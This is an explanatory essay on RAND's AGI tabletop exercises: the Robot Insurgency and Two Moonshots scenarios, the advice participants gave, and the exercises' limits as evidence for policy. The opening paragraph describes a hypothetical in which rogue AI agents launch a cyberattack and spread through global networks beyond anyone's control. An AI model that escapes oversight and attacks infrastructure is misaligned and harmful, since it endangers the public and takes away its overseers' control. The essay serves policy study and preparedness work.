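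RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack hits the US and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, investigators trace it to AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks outside anyone's control. Participants wanted very different and sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems and identify an attacker, tougher infrastructure with backup communications, and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many thought that once rogue agents had spread that far, an effective response might be almost impossible.

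The demand for faster identification arose partly because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity in the first round. Knowing how much that identity mattered is still useful. If participants had recommended the same response to China and to a rogue AI, faster identification would have been less urgent.

The other October 2025 report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), says more about the disputed questions. It summarises six runs of an exercise in which China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the scenario, an American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

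Everyone faced the same events, but their advice depended on what they already believed. People who thought reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

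A single storyline can reveal which disputed questions matter, as long as its author doesn't answer them. The organisers of the exercise fixed the crisis but left open how much of an advantage AGI would bring and how dangerous it would be. Participants supplied their own answers and based their recommendations on them. By contrast, *AI 2027* settles both of its main cruxes. A minister could first use the exercise to find out what her advisers disagree about, then commission scenarios that branch on those questions.

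The exercises have important limits as evidence. The reports describe what participants said in a room, and people may behave differently when the danger is real and their careers depend on the decision. RAND didn't compare the players with similar officials who had read eight futures or an ordinary briefing. It also selected participants for their careers and knowledge, so the capabilities they listed as missing may be the ones people like them usually ask for. If takeoff is fast, the first serious crisis may leave no time to build those capabilities.

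RAND has continued the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning systems. Richard Girven co-wrote both that report and the 2016 assessment that found so little testing of structured techniques. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has now run hundreds of simulations.

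Girven wrote in October 2025 that RAND would eventually combine the findings from different scenarios. That could show which preparations participants request in every crisis and which they request only in some, such as one involving a rogue AI. With so many sessions, RAND could also randomly give some groups a single crisis and others a short set of scenarios, then ask each group to write a response plan. Independent experts could score the plans without knowing which groups wrote them.
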